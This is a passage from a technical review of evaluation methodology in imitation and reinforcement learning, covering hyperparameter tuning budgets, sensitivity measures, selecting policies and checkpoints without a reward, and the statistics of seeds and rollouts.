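A is best with default settings, B after 30 tries, and C at the optimum. B passes A at the ninth try, and C passes B only at the 256th. A paper that reported only each method's highest score would rank C first, although three quarters of readers with 30 tries would not find C's good configuration.

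The expected best is an average over lucky and unlucky searches. At nine tries, B's average is slightly above A's score, but 39% of searches still end with a best score of 0.4. A plot of the curve is more useful if it also shows the spread across searches.

### Estimating the curve from trained agents

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues used this curve to compare 15 training methods. Their own method, ADVISOR, is for tasks where the expert knows something the learner can't see, such as the map of a maze. It adjusts the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning in each situation. The researchers trained 50 random configurations of every method on each of nine small tasks, then plotted the expected best result from k configurations, for k from 1 to 45.

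The expected best score among k agents is estimated by averaging the best score from every possible group of k out of the 50 agents. This estimate is unbiased, but it depends heavily on a single agent when k is close to 50. The top agent belongs to k/50 of the groups, so its score makes up 20% of the weight in the average at k = 10 and 90% at k = 45.

The main results, at k = 10, group the methods into families and show each family's best member on each task. Plain reinforcement learning has one member and ADVISOR has four, so with ten tries per method, the first family gets 10 tries and the second gets 40. The best ADVISOR member also changes with the task. In a maze with lava, plain ADVISOR scores 0.18 and a version that learns from demonstrations scores 0.96. In a variant where the agent has to keep switching on the light, plain ADVISOR scores 0.77 and the demonstration version scores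 0.03. But grouping can't explain ADVISOR's lead in that variant, because no method outside the family scores above 0.04.

For another task, a grid where the agent sees only its surroundings, Weihs and colleagues tuned a competitor instead. They trained behavioural cloning with 100 learning rates for each of 28 combinations of what the expert and the learner could see. They picked the rate that best reproduced the expert's actions in each combination, then used the average of the 28 rates for every method. If ADVISOR wins with a learning rate chosen for cloning, its win can't be due to its own tuning. But a loss would be hard to interpret, and the ranking of the other methods tells us little, since none of them had its own learning rate.

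Training a single agent for their realistic 3D navigation tasks could take a week of processor time, so they mostly used settings from earlier papers for those tasks. The paper's results on those tasks therefore measure something different from its results on the others.

### What published defaults leave out

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much default hyperparameters can understate a method's performance. They trained ten imitation and offline reinforcement learning methods on 114 datasets, trying about 200 configurations for most method-dataset pairs. For six of the methods, they compared tuned results with results from a widely used library's defaults on 25 environments. The average of the middle half of the normalised scores was 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 after tuning.

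The tuned figure is the average score of the best quarter of configurations for each method and dataset, so it doesn't reflect an extreme search. If scores were spread evenly, it would equal the expected best of only seven random tries.

Tuning also changed the order of the methods. Across 49 datasets, BCQ was ahead of another offline method, IQL (implicit Q-learning), with the original code and published settings, but fell behind it after tuning. Behavioural cloning, often near the bottom of earlier rankings, moved to around the middle on continuous-control tasks such as walking and manipulation.

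On those tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 tries, but the ranking took longer to settle. When several methods are close together, a small late gain can swap two of them, so a score that has stopped improving is poor evidence that the ranking is final. On Atari games, by contrast, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 tries while the scores kept rising.

Running more seeds doesn't make up for trying too few configurations. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds for 92% of method-dataset pairs. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

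An old method can regain its lead after retuning. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) describe a case from Atari in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. A method called SiMPLe beat Rainbow, then the leading method, when agents could take only 100,000 actions. Rainbow's settings had come from a benchmark with 200 million game frames. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the shorter training time and beat SiMPLe without changing the algorithm.

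### Why equal budgets can be unfair

Giving every method the same number of tries is better than tuning only one, but it may still tune some methods less thoroughly than others. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave each method 30 tries in the 2023 version of their comparison, which reversed the earlier ranking, although the number of hyperparameters to search ranged from 7 to 18.

Suppose half the values of each hyperparameter work, and a configuration succeeds only if all its values work. With 7 hyperparameters, one configuration in 128 succeeds, and 30 random tries have a 21% chance of finding one. With 18 hyperparameters, one in 262,144 succeeds, and the chance falls to about 0.01%.

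Real searches are much less extreme because many settings hardly matter, and a setting with no effect doesn't make a random search less efficient. Omi and colleagues measured each setting's influence by how strongly its value correlated with the ranking of the scores. For VQ-BeT, a cloning method with 12 tuned settings, the top three typically accounted for about 75% of the total influence. But this measure can miss a setting whose best value lies in the middle of its range, because scores rise up to that value and fall beyond it, which leaves little overall correlation.

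Which settings matter most also depends on the dataset. For ACT (action chunking with transformers), the learning rate mattered most overall, but the action horizon mattered most on some kitchen, maze and Humanoid datasets. Tuning only the learning rate would therefore put ACT at a disadvantage on those datasets.

The search ranges matter as much as the number of settings, and researchers usually know best which ranges suit their own method. Weihs and colleagues drew every method's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. About 46% of those draws are above 0.01, which is more than 30 times the rate they used for one of their navigation tasks. For the main setting of their own method, ADVISOR, they drew from a list of just four values. Baselines need equally well-chosen lists for their own settings.

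Researchers can check whether a range is too narrow by looking at where the best values fall within it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against a wide range of values and warns that a badly placed range can miss the best value. Omi and colleagues measured how often configurations had a value near the edge of its range, and compared the best tenth of configurations with the full set. The typical difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so wider ranges probably wouldn't have helped most methods much.

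Tries can also differ greatly in the time and practice they require. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) reports that GAIL needed 128,000 practice episodes and about two days for each policy, while other methods produced suitable policies in hours or less. If every method got the same number of processor hours, GAIL would get far fewer tries. An equal limit on practice episodes would restrict GAIL even more, since methods that learn only from recordings need none during training.

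*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts evaluation episodes instead. It trains 16 policies for each of 60 configurations and simulates a search that chooses which configuration to test next. The expected success rate is 80% after 35 evaluations and 84% after 200. This measure is useful when training is easy and testing is slow or difficult, as it may be on a physical robot, but it leaves out the compute needed to train the candidates.

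### One setting for all tasks, or one for each

Researchers also have to decide whether a method may use different settings on each task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a method gains from this freedom:

sensitivity = average score with the best configuration for each task − average score with the best single configuration for all tasks.

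They first rescale the scores so that tasks with large returns don't dominate. An invented example with three configurations shows the calculation.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration X | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Configuration Y | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Configuration Z | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Choosing X for task 1 and Y for task 2 gives an average of 0.85. The best single choice for both tasks is Z, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20. Observation normalisation could raise this measure, because its best value in the large imitation sweep depended on the environment.

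Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six versions with added normalisation. They tried 625 configurations on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each. Three versions rescaled the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action. These three scored higher than ordinary PPO with separate tuning for each robot, but they were also more sensitive.

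For two of these changes, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score. By the definition of sensitivity, the best single configuration for each change therefore scored lower than ordinary PPO's. A researcher would recommend these changes after tuning for each robot, but reject them after using a single configuration for all robots.

A second measure counts how many hyperparameters must be tuned separately for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Two methods can have the same sensitivity even though one depends on one hyperparameter and the other on many. Both measures depend on the chosen tasks and on how finely the search covers each range. Adding easy tasks, where every configuration does well, can make a method look less sensitive.

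*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a newer measure, worst-setting retention, which subtracts a baseline from the worst and best configurations' scores and then divides the worst by the best. It introduces a method that learns from comparisons between outcomes and tests it with nine combinations of learning rate and number of update passes. On a lunar landing task, the new method retained 0.89 and PPO 0.54. On Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, PPO retained 0.92 and the new method 0.74. In an earlier test with three seeds, the new method had seemed the least sensitive overall, but a preregistered test with ten seeds didn't support this.

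### When a small change ruins a result

Drolet and colleagues tested what happens when settings are slightly wrong. In their simulated task, a two-armed robot has to fit an adapter with four holes onto four pegs, with about 1 mm to spare. They tuned six methods with Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration. They scored each configuration by the environment's reward, which may be unavailable in practice. They say only that they tried "many" configurations, so readers can't tell how many each method got.

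Next, they raised or lowered each tuned method's numerical settings by 15% in various combinations. The table gives the standardised rewards with 200 demonstrations and no added noise.

| | Tuned settings | Shifted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| GAIL | 0.44 | −1.35 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| ACT | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| DAgger | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Implicit behavioural cloning | 0.40 | 0.25 |
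| Expert | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The expert's score also drops, even though it has no settings to shift, because the researchers standardised the two sets of results separately. Each method's score is therefore best compared with the expert's score in the same column. With shifted settings, five methods stay close to the expert, and GAIL falls far below it.

Drolet and colleagues conclude that GAIL is the most sensitive method, but a 15% shift affects some hyperparameters much more than others. Lowering GAIL's tuned discount factor of 0.99 by 15% shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about six, while the same percentage change in a learning rate is usually minor. The four methods that learn only from recordings have no discount factor, so this test may exaggerate GAIL's disadvantage. Shifting the effective horizon by 15% instead would be fairer.

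A single setting can matter even more in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, LEOS-IL, learns from six demonstrators whose data mix good and poor actions. It scores every observation–action pair, treats a fixed fraction of the pairs, those with the highest scores, as expert data, and updates this selection during training. The table shows returns on Ant, averaged over five seeds, when 10% or 50% of the data actually came from the expert.

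| Fraction selected | 10% expert data | 50% expert data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,888 | – |
| 0.10 | 5,932 | 5,404 |
| 0.15 | 3,663 | – |
| 0.20 | 1,757 | – |
| 0.30 | – | 5,809 |
| 0.50 | – | 6,085 |
| 0.55 | – | 4,109 |
| 0.60 | – | 3,641 |
| 0.70 | – | 2,383 |

When 10% of the data is expert, raising the method's setting for the expert fraction from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers its score by about 4,200 points. That is nearly its whole lead over behavioural cloning, which scored 1,473 and was the best competitor that had to use the same mixed data. The main comparison set the fraction to its true value, which a user with real recordings wouldn't know, and gave the competing methods no similar help.

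However, selecting too much data is riskier than selecting too little, because it brings poor actions into the expert data rather than only discarding some good ones. A fraction of 0.10 works well in both conditions, so a cautious user could choose it without knowing the true share.

The two sensitivity measures therefore differ widely on the same results. With 10% expert data, the worst fraction gets only 30% of the best return, so a bad guess can lose most of the return. But retuning for each condition helps little, because using 0.10 in both lowers the average return by only about 6% compared with the best fraction for each.

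### Whether good settings carry over

Researchers who lack the resources to tune often borrow settings from an earlier paper. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested how well this works for two Atari agents, varying 12 kinds of hyperparameters over 26 games in about 108,000 training runs. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values they tried under different conditions and measured how much the rankings changed. A score of 0 means the ranking never changed, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning.

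Good hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short training to long training, and least of all between games. The best batch sizes for one game could be among the worst for another. Both agents were variants of the same basic algorithm, so the results don't show that settings for GAIL would suit a method without a discriminator.

Omi and colleagues found that borrowed settings work better when they come from many tasks. They pooled the best tenth of a method's configurations from each training environment, then took the median of each numerical setting and the most common choice for the others. On held-out environments, the resulting defaults scored 0.70, about halfway between the library's defaults (0.47) and full tuning (0.93). They required no tuning on the new environment, but they relied on large searches on earlier ones, which are unlikely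 to exist for a newly published method.

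## Choosing settings and checkpoints without a reward

Most of the searches described so far score each configuration by the environment's reward. But imitation learning is meant for tasks where nobody has written a reward. Someone training a robot from demonstrations can train 25 policies but has no returns to rank them by. The same problem comes up within a single training run, which may produce dozens of checkpoints of very different quality.

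### An assumption that tuning breaks

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that researchers should tune an algorithm under the conditions in which people will use it. An adversarial method interacts with the environment during training, so researchers may also use interaction to tune it, but not the reward. If the reward were available, reinforcement learning could maximise it directly. A score obtained by tuning on the reward therefore measures how well a method works in a setting where people don't need imitation learning.

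For many robot tasks, nobody can write a good reward for every step, but a program or a person can tell whether the task succeeded, for example whether the nut ended up on the rod. Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their argument to tasks where such a success signal doesn't exist, costs too much or could bias the policy. Imitation is still useful when the signal exists, because a reward that comes only at the end of a long task is hard to learn from by trial and error. But using the signal to choose among 25 policies, with 50 rollouts each, takes 1,250 rollouts, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a physical robot.

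### Four substitutes for the reward

A proxy metric is a quantity that researchers use to choose settings when they can't consult the reward. Hussenot and colleagues tested four kinds.

| Proxy metric | What it measures | Needs rollouts? |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Mean squared difference between the policy's and the expert's actions, at the expert's observations | No |
| State distance | Wasserstein distance between the expert's observations and those the agent reaches | Yes |
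| Random network distillation | How badly a network trained on the expert's observations copies a fixed random network on the agent's observations | Yes |
| Learned return | Sum of the method's own learned reward over an episode | Yes |

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of observations is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to form the other. For points on a line, it can be computed by sorting both sets, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps. The study scales every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, then uses a faster approximation of the distance.

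An invented example shows why rollouts matter. An expert walks from position 0 to position 10 in ten steps of length 1. Policy A copies the expert except at position 0, where it stands still. Policy B always takes steps of length 0.6.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Final position | 0 | 6 |
| State distance (unscaled) | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Policy A never leaves the start, but it scores better than policy B on action error because nine of the ten test observations come from positions A would never reach. B scores better on state distance.

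State distance ignores the order in which the agent visits states, and the scaling can magnify an irrelevant sensor, as it can for a discriminator. Distances between raw camera images also mean little, so using this measure for image-based policies would first require a network that summarises each image as a short list of numbers.

### A hundred simulated practitioners

The study covers nine simulated tasks: the five walking and running tasks, and four robot-hand tasks (pen, door, hammer and relocate, which means moving an object to a target). The demonstrations came from trained agents for the walking and running tasks and from a public "expert" dataset for the hand tasks. The three methods were behavioural cloning, an adversarial method close to DAC, and PWIL, which rewards the agent for staying near the expert's steps. The researchers drew 100 random configurations for each method on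 each task and trained each configuration with five seeds, for a total of 13,500 agents.

They then simulated practitioners with a tuning budget of 25 configurations, drawn at random from the 100. Each practitioner saw only one metric for the trained policies and kept the policy with the best value. The researchers then looked up that policy's true return. They repeated this 20 times for each seed, giving 100 practitioners per metric.

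When practitioners chose settings and checkpoints by the true return, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Cloning did significantly better than the expert on the pen task. There is no reason to expect a method that only copies to surpass its expert, so Hussenot and colleagues attribute this result to the selection process, which keeps the highest of many scores.

State distance was the best proxy for all three methods. Using it to choose both the method and its settings gave average returns close to the expert's on both groups of tasks. Action error was a worse proxy, though settings chosen with it still reached at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of method and task. Random network distillation worked well on the running tasks but not on the hand tasks, perhaps because the hand tasks start from more varied situations.

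Learned return usually did even worse than action error. An adversarial method's learned reward changes with its discriminator, so the same learned return can mean different things in two runs. The sweep also drew the reward formula at random. If D is 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps, the learned return is 693 under −ln(1 − D) and −693 under ln D. Because the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, learned return ranks an agent trained with the first higher, however the two agents behave. PWIL's reward doesn't come from a changing discriminator, but it only bounds the distance PWIL tries to reduce, and the researchers suspect that the bound is too loose on the hand tasks.

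On the hand tasks, all three methods scored far higher when practitioners selected by true return than when they used any proxy. Published results tuned on the reward may therefore greatly overstate how well these methods perform when no reward is available. Part of the gap comes from flaws in the proxies, so a better proxy could narrow it.

A proxy can also favour one method over another. Choosing the method by action error gave roughly cloning's results even where another method was better, because cloning is trained to minimise that error. State distance could favour PWIL for a similar reason, but the methods chosen with it did about as well as the best one.

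The researchers also let practitioners choose among 20 checkpoints from each run instead of taking the final policy, which is a form of early stopping. With state distance as the metric, this nearly always helped unless the agent had already almost solved the task, and it helped PWIL most on the hand tasks. It also requires more testing. The study used 10 episodes for each state distance, so testing 20 checkpoints from each of 25 configurations takes 5,000 episodes.

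These results come from simulators that provide the full state, with skilled and consistent experts. Hussenot and colleagues leave camera images and flawed demonstrations to future work. Flawed demonstrations could be a serious problem for state distance, because it would give a better score to a policy that copied a clumsy operator's detours.

### Borrowing settings from another task

A practitioner can also tune on tasks that do have a reward and reuse the settings. Hussenot and colleagues tested this by picking the configuration with the best average normalised score on some source tasks and applying it to a new task. Using more source tasks consistently helped, but even with all the other tasks in the group, the reused settings did worse than settings chosen by state distance on the new task. This may be because the tasks need different settings, or because a configuration did well on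 the source tasks through a lucky seed.

Settings carried over better within the hand tasks and within the running tasks than between the two groups, though transfer between groups often worked too. Cloning's settings carried over well from the hand tasks to the running tasks but not in the other direction. Transfer worked worst for Humanoid and relocate, the hardest task in each group. Cloning's settings transferred better overall than those of the other two methods, so a benchmark that runs every method with settings tuned on other tasks probably gives cloning an advantage.

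Reusing the stopping time on a new task, along with the other settings, almost always did worse than not stopping early. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints by state distance in all the main transfer tests, so even these results required rollouts on the new task.

In the robomimic study, Mandlekar and colleagues tuned their methods on experienced operators' data for Square and Transport, then used the same settings on Tool Hang and on a real robot. BC-RNN succeeded in 96.7% of rollouts on the real version of Lift but only 3.3% on the real Tool Hang. On the simulated Tool Hang, given object poses, it scored 19.3% to plain cloning's 29.3%, although it had led by 54 points on Transport. Given images, it led plain cloning on Tool Hang by 67.3% to 20.0%. Memory may not help on Tool Hang when the policy is given object poses, or the borrowed settings may suit BC-RNN badly. Retuning both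 methods on Tool Hang would show which explanation is right.

### Why the lowest validation loss picks poor checkpoints

In ordinary supervised learning, researchers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out data. Another common choice is the last checkpoint. Mandlekar and colleagues tested their policies in simulation throughout training, so they could compare the checkpoints chosen by each rule with the best one from the same run. The chosen checkpoints had success rates 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's.

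Holding out more data didn't fix this. With 30% of the demonstrations held out, the best BC-RNN checkpoints succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts on Square and 64.0% on Transport, while the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7% and 0.7%. The loss usually reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300 of 2,000, but success often kept rising long afterwards, even as the loss rose. Success also varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints late in training, so the last checkpoint may be a poor one.

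Overconfidence may explain part of this. If BC-RNN predicted a single bell curve with spread σ instead of a mixture, the loss for a prediction error e would be

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ + a constant.

Suppose that training reduces the typical error from 0.05 to 0.03 while the predicted spread σ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. The predictions are better, but the loss without the constant rises from −2.2 to −0.1 because σ is now far too small for the remaining error. This does little harm on the robot, since the study's program replaces the predicted spread with a tiny fixed one during rollouts.

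Measuring the action error directly avoids this problem but not the others. Pan and colleagues compared held-out squared error with success on Tool Hang for regression and flow policies, varying the flow policy's number of steps.

| | Success rate | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, regression | 0.18 | 0.084 |
| Transformer, flow with 1 step | 0.06 | 0.093 |
| Transformer, flow with 9 steps | 0.68 | 0.089 |
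| DiT, regression | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| DiT, flow with 1 step | 0.62 | 0.082 |
| DiT, flow with 9 steps | 0.76 | 0.080 |

Going from one step to nine raised the transformer's success rate by 62 points but barely changed its error. With the DiT, regression had the lowest error but by far the lowest success rate.

Pan and colleagues propose a different measure, the off-manifold norm, which is how they found that flow stays closer than regression to the experts' actions when the robot is off course. The program finds the k most similar recorded situations and collects the expert's actions there as the columns of a matrix A. For the policy's action a, the norm is

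min over c of ‖a − Ac‖,

which is the part of the action that no weighted combination of those expert actions can reproduce. The formula has a gap, though. An action of all zeros always has a norm of 0, because c = 0 reproduces it. If zero means "don't move", a policy that never moves gets a perfect score.

### Robots that never start

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* compares held-out action errors with success rates in 930 rollouts on a low-cost arm putting a green ball in a basket. The study tested 82 policies of four types, each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Within each type, policies with lower error tended to succeed more often, but the correlation was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would predict. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error didn't predict success.

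Across types, the error was misleading. With 200 demonstrations, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed demonstrations had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this reversal comes from the scoring, because later steps are harder to predict and the error covers 100 future steps for ACT but only 24 for Diffusion Policy.

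Comparing two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0.5, is fairer because both are scored over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. SmolVLA's arm often never left its resting position. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as π0.5. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the demonstrator always started moving. Four SmolVLA policies that differed only in their seed started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts, while their errors differed by about 1%. A few rollouts per policy would expose most failures of this kind.

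The same study found that loss and action error can move in opposite directions. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every amount of data, then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. The action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Early stopping on the loss would have picked the first checkpoint every time. The robot tests used only the final policies, so they don't show how much worse the first checkpoints would have been.

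### RACE

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, introduce a score that ranks checkpoints using only held-out successful recordings, without rollouts of the candidates. It addresses two faults of an average error: some errors are harmless, and the steps after a serious error matter less because the robot would no longer be on the recorded path. The score works as follows:

1. At each recorded observation, the policy predicts an action chunk. The program measures its distance δ from the recorded chunk, separately for groups of actions such as movement and rotation.
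2. The program finds the k most similar recorded observations and measures how much the chunks recorded there differ from one another. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the threshold η, which is tight where the demonstrations agree and loose where they vary.
3. A group scores 1 if δ is at most η, and exp(1 − δ/η) otherwise. A formula that gives extra weight to low scores combines the groups into one score for the step.
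4. The program multiplies the step scores from the start of the recording up to each step, then averages these running products over all steps and recordings.

In a hypothetical ten-step recording with a single action group, policy A's error stays within the threshold except at step 3, where it is three times the threshold. Policy B's error exceeds the threshold by 10% at every step.

| | Average of step scores | RACE |
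|---|---|---|
| Policy A, large error at step 3 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Policy A, large error at step 9 instead | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Policy B, small errors throughout | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The plain average ranks A slightly above B, while RACE ranks B clearly above the version of A that errs early. But RACE also ranks the version of A that errs late above B, even though dropping an object just before the goal is still a failure.

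Kim and colleagues tested the score on flow policies for eight simulated two-arm tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's true success rate with 200 rollouts. A rank correlation of 1 means a score ranks the checkpoints correctly, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse order.

| Score on held-out demonstrations | Rank correlation | Best checkpoint in top 3 | Best checkpoint in top 5 |
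|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 75% | 95% |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 54% | 72% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 59% | 75% |
| Action error | −0.22 | 8% | 20% |
| Random choice | 0 | 25% | 42% |

The correlation for validation loss varied widely between tasks. On six tasks, it was between 0.77 and 0.97, slightly better on average than RACE's. On the other two, making coffee and sorting cans, it was −0.40 and −0.89. RACE's main advantage is that its correlation was at least 0.59 on every task. A user can't tell in advance whether validation loss will work on a new task.

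RACE has hyperparameters too, including k and the quantile, and the results in the table use settings tuned for each task. Averaged over three sources of recordings, the correlation was 0.80 with tuned settings and 0.69 with one shared configuration. Tuning requires success rates for some checkpoints, which RACE's users want to avoid measuring, so 0.69 is a better guide for a new task. It is still well above the off-manifold norm's average of 0.48 over the same sources.

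The average action error doesn't show whether a policy's mistakes happen at critical moments. In another test, Kim and colleagues added noise to one trained policy in two ways, either a little at every step or more at critical moments, such as aligning a lid with its box. Both raised the action error by about 2.5%. Noise at every step lowered success by 4 points and RACE's score by 1.4%, while noise at critical moments lowered them by 40 points and 52.7%.

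The researchers also ran 1,800 rollouts on a real arm, 30 for each of ten checkpoints on each of six tasks. For Diffusion Policy, validation loss and action error both ranked the checkpoints in roughly the reverse order of their success, while RACE's ranking agreed with success on all three tasks. For π0.5, those two measures did moderately well, but RACE did better. These tests again used task-specific settings.

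RACE ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, so Kim and colleagues recommend using it to draw up a shortlist for testing. In the simulated tasks, testing only its top five of 12 checkpoints would have cut the number of rollouts by 58% and still included the best checkpoint in 95% of runs.

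## Seeds, rollouts and the size of a real difference

A chosen checkpoint's measured score still depends on chance in three ways. The same policy succeeds in some rollouts and fails in others. Training the same configuration with a new seed produces a different policy. And a new hyperparameter search might have chosen a different configuration.

### The margin of error

If a policy's true success rate is p and researchers test it on n independent rollouts, the standard error of the measured rate is

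√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.8 and 50 rollouts, the standard error is √(0.16/50), or 5.7 percentage points. About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 11 points, of the true rate, so a policy with a true success rate of 80% will usually score between 69% and 91%.

The margin is wider for the difference between two policies because both scores are uncertain. If both policies have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested on 50 rollouts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.16/50), or 8 points, and the margin is about 16 points. Scores of 90% and 80% could therefore come from two equally good policies.

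In the robomimic study, BC-RNN beat plain behavioral cloning by 5 points on Square with object poses. Each method was scored on 150 rollouts, so the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points even if seeds add no variation, and the 5-point lead could be noise. The 54-point lead on Transport is far too large to be rollout noise.

Seeds add a second term. Suppose the true success rates of policies trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 6 points around an average of 80%. With S seeds and R rollouts for each, the standard error of the average is roughly

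√(0.06²/S + 0.16/(S × R)).

| Seeds | Rollouts per seed | Total rollouts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 2.6 |

Ten seeds with 15 rollouts each do almost as well as three seeds with 500 each, using a tenth of the rollouts. But they require seven more training runs, so the better choice depends on whether training or testing takes more resources. It also depends on the claim, since rollouts alone are enough to decide whether to use a particular trained policy, but showing that one algorithm beats another takes several seeds.

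### The best of 40 checkpoints

For policies that used object poses, the success rates Mandlekar and colleagues report are the best of 40 evaluations. Suppose all 40 checkpoints had a true success rate of 80% and researchers tested each on 50 independent rollouts. The best score would average about 91% by luck alone. Averaging over three seeds doesn't remove this bias, because every seed's score is too high by about the same amount.

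The table shows the average best score for different true rates and numbers of checkpoints, again with 50 rollouts per checkpoint.

| True rate of every checkpoint | Best of 5 | Best of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 65% |
| 80% | 86% | 91% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.9% |

If each method reports its best checkpoint, a method with 40 saved checkpoints would appear 5 points better than an equally good method with five. This bias can also hide real differences. The gap between true rates of 80% and 95% shrinks from 15 points to 9 when both methods report the best of 40.

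Reporting the maximum also makes results look more consistent than they are. At a true success rate of 80%, the standard deviation is 5.7 points for a single evaluation but 2.2 for the best of 40. BC-RNN scored 84% with all three seeds on Square, and this effect may be part of the reason.

Real checkpoints aren't independent. Neighbouring ones behave alike, and they tend to succeed and fail together when researchers test them from the same starting positions, so there are fewer chances for a lucky score. Some checkpoints are also better than others, so part of the best one's lead is real. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new rollouts removes the bias from picking the highest score, and researchers don't need to estimate how large that bias was.

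*JEPA Policy* shows how much the reporting rule can matter. It evaluates each policy 30 times during training, mostly with 40 rollouts each time, and compares its method with Pan and colleagues' two-step policy on nine simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| What the paper reports | Two-step policy | New method | Gain in points | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
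| Best of 30 evaluations | 77.4 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 9 of 9 |
| Average of the last 5 | 63.1 | 68.4 | 5.3 | 8 of 9 |
| Average of all 30 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 4.7 | 8 of 9 |
| Last checkpoint | 62.5 | 67.5 | 5.1 | 5 of 9 |

Choosing the best checkpoint raises both methods' scores by about 15 points, but the new method's gain over the baseline hardly changes because the same rule applies to both. Comparing the new method's best-checkpoint score of 83.0 with another paper's last-checkpoint result would be badly misleading. The number of improved tasks is less stable than the average gain, and improvement on five of nine tasks would not by itself be evidence that the new method is better.

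### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made seeds a prominent concern in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical hyperparameters but different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016.

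That p-value shouldn't be taken literally, because neighbouring points on a learning curve depend on each other and the paper doesn't say how it chose the split. But the example shows that two averages of five runs can differ visibly without a real difference between the groups. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some papers reported only their best few runs.

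Henderson and colleagues recommended reporting confidence intervals. On Walker2d, the algorithm ACKTR had a 44% higher return than DDPG, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%. They also suggested checking whether there are enough runs by multiplying the measured returns by 1.25, resampling the original and scaled returns many times, and counting how often a test detects the artificial improvement. If the test often misses the 25% gain, the experiment needs more seeds.

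### Summarising scores over many tasks

Benchmarks usually combine several tasks, which gives researchers more data but also more ways to summarise it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend three tools that work with only 3 to 10 runs per task.

The interquartile mean sorts the normalised scores from all tasks and seeds together, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the invented scores 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 6.0, the ordinary mean is 1.2 because of the outlier 6.0, while the interquartile mean is 0.65. The median also resists outliers, but it uses less of the data and so needs more runs to detect the same improvement.

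A stratified bootstrap interval shows how much the summary could change with new seeds:

1. For each task separately, the program draws as many runs as there are, with replacement, so some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. It computes the interquartile mean of the resampled scores from all tasks.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

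Three runs on one task can produce only ten different resamples, which is too few for a useful interval. Three runs on each of ten tasks can produce ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. Since every resample contains the same tasks, the interval covers uncertainty about new seeds on those tasks but not about other tasks.

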